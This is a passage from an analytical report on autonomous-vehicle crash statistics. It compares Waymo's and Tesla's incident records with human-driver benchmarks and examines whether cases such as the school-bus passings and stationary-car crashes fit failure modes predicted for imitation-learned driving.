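| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98) |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–99.7) |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94) |
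| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92) |

An earlier analysis by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found the same 96 per cent reduction at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent.

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. These counts don't show how often a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead and how often another vehicle hit the Waymo.

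*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared the crash rates of automated vehicles with those of human drivers in police records. It counted only the automated vehicles' crashes that a typical driver would probably report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

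Few other companies publish their mileage, so Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types instead. This method can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often, but it can cover every operator that reports crashes to NHTSA. The share of driverless crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46.

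In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times (5 to 23) for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind. Waymo accounts for at least 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in Jang's data. If the same ratio holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, its cars hit the vehicle ahead in about nine of them, whereas human drivers would be expected to have roughly 85 such crashes.

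#### Do these patterns match the failures predicted for imitation?

Waymo does best in the crash types that most resemble the predicted failures. Drift should make cars leave the road, but Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72. Missing examples should cause misjudged gaps at junctions, and copying late braking should make the automated car hit the one in front. All of these crashes appear to be much rarer for Waymo than for human drivers.

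This is strong evidence that a deployed system can avoid such crashes, but weak evidence about cloning. A perfect clone of average drivers would crash about as often as they do, so Waymo's low rate suggests either that its cars do more than imitate or that they imitate driving that is much better than average. The benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo would also like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

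Empty cars also lower the injury figures for driverless cars. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers, which left fewer people to be hurt. In the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless cases and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity. They probably have less effect on the figures for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. Waymo's rate of those crashes was also 82 per cent below the benchmark.

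### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

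Waymo explained in its recall report that its software included features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A release deployed widely in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes wrongly treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car moved off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and reported no collisions from the fault.

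If this account is right, the car made its mistake because two of its designed behaviours conflicted and a change to the prediction software led it to choose the wrong one, not because of drift, missing examples or bad examples. The car had stopped where a careful driver would have, so it had not drifted into an unfamiliar position, and it had responded to the bus. An engineer who saw only the video could easily have blamed a shortage of school buses in the training data.

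Waymo's vehicles kept illegally passing school buses after the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop operating while the buses were running, as the district had requested. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

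One of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

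The question suggests the software was uncertain about what its sensors showed, so perception may have contributed, but a person made the decisive mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. If engineers trained software to imitate local drivers without checking the recordings, they could easily collect bad examples of this situation. Nothing in the official documents suggests that Waymo's software learned the behaviour that way.

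In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The causes of the later incidents are still unknown. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if a camera or witness catches it, so the lack of citations doesn't show that the problem is solved.

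#### Floods, closed roads and a hidden child

Other Waymo cases are more plausibly due to missing training examples. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In June, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo systems whose software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. Flooded roads and closed freeways are rare in ordinary driving. But Waymo's long-tail dataset has a category for construction zones, so its engineers had at least some recordings of them. The construction-zone failure could also lie in detecting the closure or planning a way around it.

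In January, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) states that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. A hazard like this leaves little time to react, so the car's speed before the child appeared may matter more than its reaction afterwards. If the human drivers a system learns from usually pass schools too fast to stop in time, the system would learn to do the same. The known facts don't establish whether that happened here.

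### Stationary Teslas and poor visibility

In August 2026, the news site Electrek matched two fatal crashes from October 2025 to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Popa describes both. In Florida, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway at about 9.25 p.m., and a lorry knocked it into another lorry. In Arizona, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway just after 3 a.m., and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that both cars had a driver-assistance system engaged and were at 0 mph.

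Nobody outside the investigations can tell why the cars stopped. Tesla blacked out the crash narrative, the software version and the field on where the system was meant to operate, and described all three as confidential business information. Several explanations fit what remains:

- The software detected an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a perception fault.
- The system stopped on purpose because the driver had not responded to warnings.
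- A learned policy braked by mistake and then stayed stopped, as Codevilla and colleagues' clones did in simulation.
- Part of the car failed mechanically or electrically.

The third explanation would be a real example of compounding error, but the public record doesn't support it any more than the others. Tesla's older Autopilot and its FSD system are different products, and with the software version hidden, it isn't clear whether a network trained by imitation was driving. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths with the same ambiguity, again from redacted records.

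The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the US regulator NHTSA escalated its investigation of Tesla's FSD system in poor visibility in March 2026. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA is concerned that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver about it.

That would primarily be a perception fault, though a lack of training clips showing such conditions could contribute. Cloning also offers no obvious way to learn the warning. A policy can copy a recorded driver who slows down when they can't see well, but that driver never tells anyone else to take over, so engineers have to add that behaviour separately. The investigation is not a finding that the system is defective.

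### How a supervisor changes the crash record

When a person supervises the system, a mistake usually leads to a crash only if that person also fails to correct it. If the system makes $e$ dangerous errors per mile and the supervisor misses a share $m$ of them, the crash rate is roughly:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = e \times m$$

Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its supervisors miss one in 1,000. Another makes an error every 10,000 miles, but its supervisors have come to trust it and miss one in 100. Both systems crash once per million miles, although the first makes ten times as many errors.

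Supervision also changes which errors appear in the crash record. A driver has several seconds to notice a car drifting towards the lane line, but perhaps one second to react to a pedestrian. Suppose a supervised clone drifts dangerously 100 times per million miles and mishandles a sudden hazard twice. If the supervisor misses one drift in 1,000 and one sudden hazard in ten, drift accounts for 98 per cent of the errors but only a third of the crashes. These numbers are invented, but crash reports from supervised cars probably tend to understate drift, the failure most closely tied to compounding error.

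Drivers supervising an automated system can also cause crashes. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The Straits Times reports that the driver told the sheriff's office an automated system was engaged. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car reached 73 mph. Both accounts could be true if the driver pressed the pedal without switching the system off. NHTSA is investigating. If Elluswamy is right, the crash is not evidence of drift, missing examples or a perception fault, even though it would count as a crash with driver assistance in use.

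The definition of "engaged" can also make crash counts harder to interpret. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted crashes in which an automated system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash. At 65 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in that time, so a person could take over and make a mistake before the crash. Espeland, who works at NHTSA, presents the counts as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims from them.

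### What incident reports leave out

US law requires companies to report certain crashes, but not the number of miles they drive. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies' crash rates could be high or low, so Waymo's results can't be assumed to apply to the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues also discarded about a quarter of the crash reports because they were duplicates, described events off public roads or weren't true crashes.

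The companies write the crash narratives themselves. Jang used a language model to classify them and compared its answers with the separate fields for damage and contact. According to those fields, the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the narratives. Jang attributes the gap to how the operators framed the crashes. In 18 per cent of crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative did not mention the airbag and the model classed the crash as too minor to report to the police.

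The definition of a serious crash can also distort comparisons. Operators sometimes tow an automated car that isn't badly damaged because it can't resume driving itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. The difference disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

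Even when a company describes a crash fully and honestly, it may be impossible to tell whether the cause was drift, missing examples or bad examples. Replaying the crash and searching recordings could separate these causes, but this requires the exact software version and the training data, which incident reports don't contain. Records of near-misses and supervisors' corrections would be more informative than crash records alone because they include errors that someone caught in time, but companies keep most of those records private too.
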